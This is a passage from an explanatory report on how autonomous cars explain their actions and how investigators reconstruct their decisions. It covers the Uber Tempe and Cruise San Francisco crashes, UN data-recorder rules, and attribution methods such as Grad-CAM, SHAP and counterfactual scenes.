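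Shen and colleagues conclude that explanations are highly necessary in near-crashes, but the correlation between near-crashes and participants' ratings of that need was only 0.18, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in the ratings. This was still the strongest correlation for any type of scene; for scenes with pedestrians, it was 0.02. Participants agreed most about a clip of sudden braking and least about one of a car gradually speeding up. The sample was small, and participants watched the videos at home, so they didn't feel the car stop.

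In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), most robotaxi users likewise stressed the need for explanations of unusual events such as accidents, emergency braking and breakdowns. Some also wanted the car to announce lane changes and acceleration, as a navigation system announces turns. Users hoped for emotional support as well as information.

A sighted passenger can often see the pedestrian, but passengers who can't see her depend on what the car tells them. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision people, concludes that timely explanations and consistent behaviour are critical to sustaining their confidence. A display of detected objects would need a spoken equivalent for these passengers.

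Researchers who study trust tend to think poorly of explanations given after the car has acted. In DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan says that explanations promote trust only if they come before the car acts, and that later ones "don't seem to do much". But trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation has corrected a passenger's understanding of the car, because a passenger who learns, for example, that the car braked for a plastic bag should perhaps trust it less.

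Testing whether people can judge the car's behaviour correctly would be more useful. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports that well-designed explanations helped drivers do this in unexpected situations. The explanations were meant to support situation awareness, which is a person's understanding of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next.

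### Distraction and unearned trust

Explanations also take up attention. A robotaxi passenger may be reading or working, and *TimelyTale* points out that even a helpful message interrupts this. Spoken messages interfere less with reading than on-screen messages do. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* recommends limiting alerts for drivers to a few occasions, such as takeover requests, sensor failures and substantial changes in driving conditions. That seems sensible for passengers too, with an option for continuous explanations.

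Unearned trust is more dangerous, especially when a driver is supposed to supervise. A wrong explanation can sound as fluent as a correct one. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) tests such errors by pairing videos of an automated car driving with accurate or deliberately wrong messages. When the car brakes for a pedestrian, the accurate message is "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A milder error replaces the pedestrian with a cyclist, and a more serious one also describes the car as "merging right" when it is slowing down.

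Passengers watching the road can catch both errors. The experiment doesn't include plausible but unfaithful messages, which would mislead even an attentive passenger.

Vague explanations can hide the car's mistakes. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared vague and detailed spoken explanations in a virtual-reality simulator. The vague ones concealed details of the situation, including errors in what the car had perceived, yet both kinds had similar benefits for passengers' anxiety and sense of safety. Passengers could therefore feel safe without knowing how well the car was perceiving the road. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and Jirotka (2025) describe a "transparency paradox", in which detailed explanations reveal minor perception errors to passengers. This gives a company that judges its explanations by passenger comfort a reason to keep them vague.

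Kim and colleagues argue in *TimelyTale* that explanations should match people's trust to what the car can do, instead of simply raising it. According to research cited in *When2Talk* (2026), showing uncertainty can help people judge a system's abilities more accurately. For example, a display might draw a faint outline around a pedestrian whom the car has detected with low confidence. A supervising driver who noticed this in time could get ready to brake, and a passenger would learn that the car sometimes has trouble recognizing people.

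## Reconstructing a decision from recorded data after a crash

Crash investigators recover the data the car stored, line up the signals on one clock, play them back and look for the step that went wrong. How much they can reconstruct depends largely on which signals engineers chose to save and which events they set to trigger saving.

An ordinary car's event data recorder stores only speed, braking and similar measurements from the seconds around an impact. It typically does so only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record (Chen and Hynd, 2025, *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*). Test cars and robotaxis can log far more, including the intermediate results that pass between software modules. Investigators had such logs after a crash in Tempe, Arizona, and another in San Francisco.

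### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. Uber gave the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) a dataset covering the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads, and supplied a playback at the investigators' request. KQED's *Safety Agency* reproduces a frame from about 1.3 seconds before impact, which shows distance bands on the road ahead, the centre lines of the mapped lanes and the path the car had taken.

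The investigators used the sensor output to build a timeline. The table gives its main entries, with speeds converted to km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | System's label for the woman | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (from radar) | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 72 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
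| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Driving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and driving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Riding along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around it no longer works; the system holds back braking for 1 second |
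| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Still in the car's lane; an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but didn't predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before. It based its predictions on an object's tracking history, meaning the places where it had already detected the object, and on a goal it assigned according to the object's label, such as "vehicle" or "bicycle". Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the history and usually treated her as stationary, even though she had been walking steadily across the road. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the system wrongly predicted that she would travel along the lane, because it expected vehicles and bicycles in a lane to do so.

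The system never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. That classification might have helped, because the system could predict a crossing from the observed speed of someone it continuously classified as a pedestrian.

The braking delay was also part of the design. The system treated a hazard as an emergency if avoiding it required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the system still could not avoid a collision within the braking limits when the second ended, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually.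 It was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The operator was supposed to cover this gap. Video from inside the car shows that she looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show.

The published limits allow an estimate of how much the one-second delay mattered. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the woman when the system recognized the emergency. If it had started braking at once, with deceleration building up at 5 m/s³, it would have slowed by 2.5t² metres per second after t seconds and hit her about 1.2 seconds later at roughly 56 km/h instead of 63. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and the same maximum deceleration of 7 m/s², the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. These figures ignore the brakes' response time, but they suggest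 that removing the delay alone would have helped little. The limit on how quickly braking could build up mattered more at that point, and the earlier failure to predict her path mattered most.

### What the modular log added

The car slowed from 72 to 70 km/h before the system recognized any emergency. The stored motion plan shows that it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction. With only a record of speed and video, investigators could have mistaken this for a first, hesitant response to the woman.

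The video alone could also be misleading about how early the car could have detected the woman. She becomes visible on both forward-facing recordings only about 2 seconds before impact, starting with her shoes, but the radar had detected her more than three seconds before that. NTSB staff who visited the site at night could see considerably better than the dashcam recording suggested.

The modular log let investigators compare each change of label with the path predicted at the same moment, and they also had a description of the rule that linked the two. They needed both to explain why the predictions jumped back and forth and to show that the rule mattered that night, which gave them a cause inside the system. Uber's stated concern about false alarms provided some of the design history. The timeline still doesn't show what made the classifier switch between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown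 object".

Most of this evidence came from Uber. A manager from Uber and another from Volvo also belonged to the group that prepared the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The investigators could partly check Uber's evidence against data from Volvo's own control modules, which had recorded 8 to 15 seconds around the impact. The two sources matched on how the car had moved, but the investigators couldn't use the Volvo data to confirm how Uber's software had classified the woman.

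Recorded data can also help answer "what if" questions. Uber ran the crash data through software from September 2018, which kept an object's history when its label changed. Uber reported that the new version correctly classified the woman at 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the new software would have handled the scene better, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the history, because the new version had other changes too.

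Volvo simulated what its factory-fitted emergency braking would have done if Uber's system hadn't switched it off. Across 20 variations of the woman's walk, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her at 30 km/h and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled forward about 6 m, dragging her. Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent and published it with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Exponent's staff spent several days at Cruise going through the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame, using Cruise's own display software.

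The most pressing question was why the car had moved again. Exponent traced this to the collision detector, which estimated the point of impact from the object tracks stored just before it. The woman was by then so close to the car that the lidar sensors used for this purpose could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The detector therefore wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The system was designed to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error prevented the system from recognizing this. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It stopped for good only after one wheel began rotating differently from the others, which the system treated as a malfunction.

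Readable rules also helped Exponent exclude the loss of the "pedestrian" label as the reason the car drove on. The system had repeatedly lost this label in the last seconds before impact, but after a collision the software treated unidentified objects like pedestrians, so the missing label did not affect whether the car pulled over or stopped. Cruise later recalled the software, which affected 950 vehicles according to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

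*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the same review to examine earlier events. The robotaxi had been tracking the woman for more than 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. As she crossed the robotaxi's lane, it more than doubled its speed because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan then became consistent with a collision, but the planner checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way. After the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. It eventually braked for an unidentified obstacle, which Koopman compares to forgetting that a pedestrian was nearby.

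Cruise's prediction model was a deep network. Investigators could see from the logs what it predicted and when, which was enough to identify what the planner had failed to account for. The published part of the review doesn't explain how the network arrived at those predictions.

Even with detailed logs, experts can disagree about whether a crash was avoidable. Exponent wrote in its summary that the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid the woman even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the second impact. But it also calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before that impact would have prevented contact. Koopman uses this calculation to argue that the car had time to stop. Koopman's case is stronger on the physics, because a car that responded to the first collision would have had about two seconds to react before it had to brake, while one that waited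 until she landed in its lane would have had to react instantly.

The aftermath also shows that a recording can mislead if it ends too early. According to Koopman, the car sent Cruise's remote staff a three-second clip of the collision that didn't include the dragging. Cruise's managers knew about the dragging by the next morning, but didn't mention it aloud in meetings with officials that day. They played or tried to play a 45-second video, intending to let the "video speak for itself". Cruise acknowledges that connection problems probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly.

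### What the UN recorder stores

Few cars on sale will carry logs as full as those of Uber's test fleet. The UN rules for automated driving, which reached their final text in June 2026 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), specify a smaller record. They provide for a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), an on-board recorder that stores the state of the automated driving system and data around safety-relevant events. Guidance from the UN working group, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, divides the contents into two kinds:

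- Time-stamped events, such as switching the system on or off, leaving the conditions it was designed for, or starting a fallback response.
- Time series, which are repeated measurements around a triggering event such as a collision. They include the vehicle's movements and information from its sensors.

Chen and Hynd, who advised the UK government on the specification, also list takeover requests, detected collisions and severe system failures among the events to record. Investigators can use the flags to establish whether a person or the system was driving, and the time series to help reconstruct what happened and how the system responded.

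The time series includes images. A correction of April 2026, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires them from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. In Tempe, this window would have covered the whole period from the first radar detection. In San Francisco, it would have missed the moment when the woman stepped into the crosswalk, 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. It would also have ended 1.8 seconds before the car came to rest, unless the wheel malfunction had triggered a second recording.

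A collision is a fairly clear trigger for recording, but near misses are harder to define, and the working group left them to a second phase. In March 2026, its members were still asking for clearer concepts and for evidence of what recording near misses would contribute to safety. A recorder triggered only by collisions and system failures might store no images of the hard stop in the pedestrian example, so the company would need a separate log to explain the stop to the passenger.

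The contents of the object list could matter even more to investigators. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists a proposal on "detected objects" and the precision of the data, submitted in February 2026 by the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. In Tempe, the central clue was a list of detected objects with their changing labels. An end-to-end car may have no such list to store.

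### The same recorder in an end-to-end car

Suppose an end-to-end car brakes two cycles too late and hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. Its recorder stores the images, the speed, the braking and a flag showing that the automated system was driving. Investigators can find the image in which she first appears and measure the delay before braking. They can't tell whether the network failed to detect her, predicted that she would stop, or detected her correctly and still produced a path in which the car braked too late. In a modular car, the object list and the predictions would usually show which of these happened.

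A record of inaction is just as ambiguous. The NTSB investigated crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia in which Fords ran into stationary cars. In both, the data showed that neither the driver nor the car's systems braked or steered in the moments before impact. The data would look the same whether the systems failed to detect the stationary car or detected it and the software ignored the detection.

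The missing information lies in the network's activations, its intermediate values. Cars usually discard these within a fraction of a second. Investigators may be able to recover them by feeding the recorded inputs through the same network again, but an exact replay has several conditions:

- **The same software.** They need the exact version, including the trained weights. The NTSB identified Uber's as 2018.071.3p1. A company that updates its fleet every few weeks has to archive every version.
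- **The same inputs.** The network may have used uncompressed images from all the cameras, as well as the route and the car's recent motion. Images stored for people to view may be compressed or come at a lower frame rate, and either difference can change the output.
- **The same memory.** Many networks carry information over from earlier images. A replay that starts 7 seconds before impact may therefore start with an empty memory unless the recorder saved its contents.
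- **The same random numbers.** Some planners draw random numbers to generate paths or text. Investigators need the seed, the number from which the computer generates the whole sequence.
- **The same order of calculation.** Graphics chips perform many additions in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. Because computers round the results, the totals can differ very slightly. This rarely matters, but it can tip a close decision between braking now and braking one cycle later.

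Investigators can test a replay by comparing its path with the one the car computed at the time, if the recorder saved it. A close match over dozens of cycles would be good evidence that the recovered activations are close to the originals. If the paths differ, the replay may not reproduce the decision the car actually made. The brake and steering record is a weaker check because a backup system may have replaced the planner's path.

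Even after a perfect replay, investigators have to work out what the activations mean. But they can use the replay to test whether the car's planned path changes when they remove the pedestrian from the images or brighten the images.

### Recording more, and what it costs

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why the machine caused an accident. For a modular car, these states would be much the same as those in Uber's log. For an end-to-end car, it is hard to choose which states to store, because nobody can say in advance which of the network's activations will be relevant.

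Storing all of a network's intermediate values would take a lot of space. If a network computes 100 million of them per cycle, at 2 bytes each and ten cycles a second, that comes to 2 gigabytes a second, 28 gigabytes for the 14-second window, or about 7 terabytes an hour. A car could hold the latest seconds in temporary memory and save them only after a trigger, but the memory would still have to record 2 gigabytes a second throughout every journey.

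Checking a replay requires far less data. A path of 64 points, each with two coordinates and a heading, takes less than a kilobyte. All 140 paths from the 14-second window would fit in about 110 kilobytes, and the software version and random seeds would add almost nothing. A rule that required these items, along with the network's actual inputs, would probably help investigators more than one that required a selection of activations. The inputs would take up most of the storage, because they include uncompressed video from several cameras.

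Manufacturers have resisted much smaller demands. In talks on ordinary event data recorders, the UN working group chose ten measurements a second over two, despite industry objections to the burden. By June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, industry and governments still disagreed about some sampling rates. In the pedestrian example, braking must begin within 0.57 seconds. A recorder taking two measurements a second would capture one or two in that time, while one taking ten a second would capture five or six.

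Recording this data also intrudes on people's privacy. The cameras record bystanders who have no say in it, and a car's route can reveal where its passengers live or which clinic they visit. Chen and Hynd include the status of the vehicle's operator among the data a DSSAD should record, and they list privacy and protection against tampering among its requirements. Some of the most intrusive data can also be the most informative. In Tempe, investigators learned from the inward-facing camera that the operator was looking down, and they needed her phone records to find out why.

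Saving data only when a crash triggers it limits the intrusion on privacy, since the car can overwrite everything outside the 14 seconds. Saving near misses as well would weaken that protection. If every hard stop counted, the car would save images of many people who had only walked close to the road, and some passengers would be recorded on an ordinary trip to work. A higher threshold would save fewer of these scenes but would also discard some of the stops that passengers and engineers most want explained.

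## Heat maps, feature rankings and counterfactual scenes

Investigators who replay the late braking exactly and recover every activation will have millions of unlabeled numbers. Three kinds of tools can help them interpret these numbers. A heat map marks the parts of an image that influenced the output. A feature ranking assigns each input a share of the output. A counterfactual scene is an altered image that changes the network's decision. Atakishiyev and colleagues class heat maps and counterfactuals as post-hoc explanations, meaning that engineers apply them to a finished network without redesigning it.

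### Gradient heat maps

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input value changes slightly. If brightening a pixel a little raises the network's braking score a lot, that pixel has a large gradient. A computer can find every pixel's gradient in one backward pass, which runs through the network's layers from output to input.

Maps made directly from pixel gradients are detailed, but *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) found that they look nearly identical for different classes, such as the cat and the dog in one photograph. In a self-driving car, the map for braking might likewise look just like the map for swerving.

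Their own method uses gradients further inside the network. It was designed for convolutional networks, which scan images for patterns. Late in such a network, each pattern detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid with high values where it found its pattern. Let A^k be the k-th feature map and y the score to explain, here the braking score. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, which is the average gradient over its Z cells:

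α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets any negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose one feature map responds to upright figures and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to open road and has a weight of −0.3. In a cell where the first has the value 2 and the second has the value 1, the total is 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.7, so the heat map highlights the cell. A cell with only open road gets −0.3, which the method sets to zero.

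That last step discards evidence against braking, which is the evidence investigators most need when they want to know why the car braked late. They can recover it by running the method on the negative of the score.

The map is also coarse. In two well-known image networks, the grid has 14 × 14 cells. If a camera covers 90 degrees, its view is 40 m wide at 20 m away, so each cell would be almost 3 m across. The pedestrian and the van she stepped out from behind could easily fall in the same cell. Driving networks may use finer grids, but a highlighted patch around a person still doesn't show that the network responded to the person.

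Another weakness of gradients is that they measure only the effect of small changes. If the braking score is already close to its maximum, slightly changing the pedestrian's pixels barely affects it, so their gradients are close to zero even though the pedestrian caused the braking. Integrated Gradients reduces this problem by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies it to the paths planned by two versions of a driving network with seven cameras. In one scene, the newer version's map highlights a road user at the front left more strongly than the older version's map does. The paper says only that this "may indicate" an additional cue, which is appropriately cautious for a comparison by eye.

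Heat maps show which regions of an image were important to the network's decision, but not which properties of those regions mattered. For example, a map that highlights a traffic light doesn't show whether the network used the light's colour.

### Dividing up the braking score

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, produces a number for each input instead of a picture. The inputs can be patches of an image or entries on an object list. The method uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who contributed to it:

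φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all inputs, S is any group of inputs that excludes input i, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. So φ_i is the average change in output from adding i, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added.

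An example with two cues shows how this works. The table gives invented braking scores for two cars, which both brake at a score of 0.5 or above.

| Cues present | Score in car A | Score in car B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Lit brake lamp only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In car A, the pedestrian contributes 0.5 when added first (0.6 − 0.1) and 0.4 when added second (0.9 − 0.5), so her attribution is the average, 0.45. The lamp contributes 0.4 when added first and 0.3 when added second, so its attribution is 0.35. The two attributions add up to 0.8, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

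If engineers remove only the pedestrian, the score is 0.5 and the car still brakes, even though the ranking suggests that she mattered most. If they remove only the lamp, the score is 0.6 and the car also brakes.

Car B has the same attributions. The pedestrian adds 0.3 or 0.6 and the lamp 0.2 or 0.5, which average 0.45 and 0.35. But car B brakes only if both cues are present. On an otherwise empty street, it would run the pedestrian over, and nobody could tell this from the ranking.

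Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions: they add up to the output, give nothing to absent inputs, and do not give an input less credit when its contribution grows. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP to a less principled ranking, but none of the conditions concerns the threshold at which a car brakes.

Engineers also have to decide what "absent" means, because most networks can't accept an input with a piece missing. Lundberg and Lee use the average output over the values the missing inputs might have had, given the inputs that are present. This method can assign importance to an input that the network ignores. If lit brake lights usually accompany pedestrians, knowing that a light is lit raises the expected braking score, even in a network that responds only to pedestrians. The common shortcut is to assume that inputs vary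 independently, which avoids this problem but tests the network on combinations that rarely occur in traffic.

The number of combinations doubles with each added input, so twenty objects give about a million. NVIDIA's driving model takes 29 milliseconds per run when it writes no reasoning, and at that speed running every combination would take more than eight hours. Engineers therefore use approximations such as Kernel SHAP, which estimates the attributions from a sample of combinations.

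### Scenes that change the decision

A counterfactual search would distinguish the two cars. It has to remove both cues to stop car A from braking, but removing either one is enough to stop car B from braking.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this idea into a calculation. They were thinking of people affected by automated decisions, who want to know what would have changed the result. Given an input x, a network f and a different output y′, the search looks for an altered input x′ that solves

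arg min_x′ max_λ λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes outputs that differ from y′, and the second penalizes distance from the original input. In practice, the computer repeats the search with larger and larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the distance d by dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. This favours answers that change only a few features.

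A counterfactual computed on a modular car's object list can be easy to read, such as "the planner would not have braked if the pedestrian had been 1.5 m further to the right". Engineers can find several counterfactuals by starting the search from different random points. Wachter and colleagues warn, though, that a feature may have been relevant even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. For example, the pedestrian may still have mattered when a counterfactual only dims the brake lamp.

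Running the same search directly on pixels usually explains nothing, because it finds tiny changes to many pixels that flip the network's answer but that a person can barely see. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples and use them to attack networks. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) point out that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent, and that a counterfactual explains a decision only when the change is meaningful. An investigator can interpret a pedestrian being further away, but not 4,000 pixels being 1% darker.

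*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes an early approach that removes whole objects from the scene to see which removals change the decision from "Stop" to "Go". *STEEX* (2022), by Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, instead limits the search for such changes to realistic images. The method first splits a street scene into a layout, which records where the road, cars and buildings are, and a set of codes for the appearance of each category. It then keeps the layout fixed while adjusting the codes in 100 small steps, and a generator network turns them back into an image.

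Jacob and colleagues tested the method on a network that takes a single image and outputs a decision to move forward or stop. More than 99.5% of the altered images produced the opposite decision. In one, the traffic light turned green and the brake lamps of the car ahead went out. As in the two-cue example, it was unclear whether both changes were necessary, so they repeated the search with only the traffic light free to change. The decision still flipped, although a stopped car was blocking the way. They also found that green or red gleams on buildings could change the decision, and an engineer could act on either finding.

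Because the layout is fixed, STEEX can't move or remove the pedestrian. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by representing a scene as up to 40 "blobs", each with its own position, size and appearance. The search can move a car closer, add one or take one away, and an engineer can limit the search to a particular object.

They also tested whether the counterfactuals help people understand a network's decisions. They trained a network to decide whether a car could turn right and gave it a deliberate flaw, which let cars on the left affect the decision too. Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning studied 16 images with the network's decisions, and half of them also saw counterfactuals. The volunteers then predicted the network's decisions on 12 new images. Those who had seen counterfactuals were right 70% of the time, against 52.5% for the others, barely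 better than chance. In written answers, 65% of the first group mentioned the left side, and nobody in the second group did. These results are encouraging, but the groups were small, the network made a simple yes-or-no decision, and about a third of the volunteers who saw counterfactuals still missed the flaw.

The generator also introduces errors. Zemni and colleagues report in their supplement that when they reconstructed the original images without trying to change the decision, the network kept its decision in only 91.3% of cases. In the rest, reconstruction alone changed the decision. Newer work tries to limit unwanted changes. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* criticizes earlier methods for tangled edits that obscure what changed the prediction, and proposes adjusting a separate code for each object.

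### Checking whether the output depends on the network

A heat map can highlight a pedestrian and look right without reflecting what the network has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test for this. They scrambled the network's learned weights, or trained it on scrambled labels, and computed the map again. A faithful map should change drastically, because the network has lost what it learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) summarizes the results as showing that some methods were insensitive to the weights or labels. Zemni and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that heat maps may act merely as edge detectors, which would highlight a pedestrian's clear edges whatever the car had responded to.

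Some heat maps change when the network's weights are scrambled, as they should. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports this test on Grad-CAM maps for a network that recognizes hand signs. After the researchers scrambled the network's last layers, the maps faded to a nearly uniform field with no trace of the hand. Such a change shows that a map depends on the weights, but the map can still highlight the wrong cause.

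Later tests altered the image. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that a method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how much worse it performed. Several methods did little better than a random ranking. Others objected that filling the gaps with a fixed colour can distort the result, because it creates images unlike any the network has seen. They proposed more natural replacements. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* adds that the scores depend on the size of the removed pieces. Two other groups showed that changes too small to see can alter an image's heat map.

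Testers have no correct answer to compare a heat map with. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that people can label where an object is, but not what evidence a network used. If a car brakes in response to brake lamps, a faithful map highlights the lamps and scores worse on any test that rewards highlighting a pedestrian. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers nearly always judge maps for segmentation, the labelling of every pixel, by how convincing they look. Its tests revealed a trade-off between faithfulness and stability that people can't see by looking at the maps.

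Counterfactual scenes are easier to check in one respect, because anyone can feed the altered image to the network and see whether the decision changes. But it remains uncertain which alteration caused the change.

### Paths, video and several sensors

Most of these methods were built for networks that label a single image, whereas a driving network may take in several seconds of video from many sensors and output a path.

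Grad-CAM works with any output that has a gradient, but it needs a single number, and a path of 64 points contains well over a hundred. Engineers have to choose one, such as the planned speed after one second for a question about braking, or the sideways position after two seconds for a question about swerving. The resulting heat maps may differ.

An alternative is to measure how far the path moves from the original when the image is changed substantially, such as by hiding whole patches. A gradient map can't be used with this measure because the squared distance from the original path is at its minimum, zero, for the unaltered image, so its gradient there is zero for every pixel.

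Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, took this approach with three end-to-end planners, each with six cameras. They divided all six images into patches and searched for a set S with a high score on

F(S) = −λ_suf ‖ŷ(S) − ŷ‖ + λ_nec ‖ŷ(V∖S) − ŷ‖

Here V is the set of all patches, ŷ is the original path, ŷ(S) is the path when only the patches in S are visible, and ŷ(V∖S) is the path when the patches in S are hidden. The first term rewards patches that are sufficient to reproduce the path, and the second rewards patches that are necessary for it. The same two properties distinguish car A, where each cue is sufficient, from car B, where each is necessary. But the formula adds the two terms, so the final map can again obscure the difference between the two cars.

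Yang and colleagues compared their method on 1,000 scenes with RISE, which hides patches at random, and EAGLE, which searches more exhaustively. The insertion score is high if revealing patches in order of rank, starting from the top, quickly restores the original path. The deletion score is low if hiding them in the same order quickly disrupts it. The ranges cover the three planners.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per scene |
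|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.59–0.74 | 0.25–0.42 | 203–1,539 |
| EAGLE | 0.81–0.88 | 0.08–0.15 | 658–6,361 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.77–0.78 | 0.11–0.21 | 174–1,270 |

The new method scores fairly close to EAGLE in about a fifth to a quarter of the time. The test favors the new method over RISE because the new method searches for patches with almost the same properties that the test measures. All three methods also hide patches with the same artificial filling, so the scores partly measure how the planners react to unnatural images.

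In a more persuasive result, Yang and colleagues used how concentrated each map was, within and across cameras, to predict which planned paths would run into an obstacle. Given one path that did and one that didn't, the prediction ranked them correctly about 77% of the time, compared with 55% to 64% for predictions based on the number and arrangement of visible objects. The maps therefore contain information about the planner's mistakes that the scene alone doesn't provide. However, these were recorded scenes, and no car drove the planned paths.

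Removing an object to test its influence is harder in video. A network may judge a pedestrian's speed from how far she moved between images, so hiding her only in the last one leaves much of the evidence in place. The maps in *TuringPAI* cover only the last image of each sequence. STEEX and OCTET edit single images, but an engineer studying a real car's decision would need to edit every image in the sequence consistently.

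Additional sensors cause the same problem. If the engineer erases the pedestrian from the camera images but not from the lidar data, the car may still brake, much as car A does when it loses one of its two cues. That wouldn't show that the cameras were irrelevant. The camera and lidar data would also conflict in a way that may never have occurred in training, so even a change in the car's path would be hard to interpret.

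### What could run in the car

Grad-CAM is the most realistic candidate for real-time use. It needs one ordinary run of the network and part of a backward pass, so a car with some spare computing power could probably produce a heat map for each decision. OCTET takes about 28 seconds per image in batches of 16, and it spends 85% of that time reconstructing the original image. Yang and colleagues say their method can't yet support real-time monitoring.

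Engineers can also train a small network to estimate explanations that are slow to calculate. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) does this for a planner tested in simulation. The explanations cover six driving rules, including avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying the speed limit. Each one measures how strongly a small change in the planned path would affect the penalty for breaking that rule. A small add-on network learns to estimate these six "pressures" and outputs them in the same planning cycle as the path.

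The add-on is fast, but the pressures it imitates depend on the path and the scene, not on how the planner arrived at the path. Two planners that produced the same path in different ways would have the same target pressures. A path that stops well short of the pedestrian might show little collision pressure, because the braking has already removed the danger. Ye and colleagues found that higher pressures tended to accompany higher risks over the following seconds, so the method is useful as a warning signal, but it is weaker evidence of what caused a decision.

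Nobody could read these explanations during an emergency, so investigators can run the slow methods afterwards if the recorder has stored everything needed for an exact replay. At the speeds Yang and colleagues report, mapping all 140 decisions in a 14-second recording would take between seven hours and just over two days.

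## Planners that decide through named concepts

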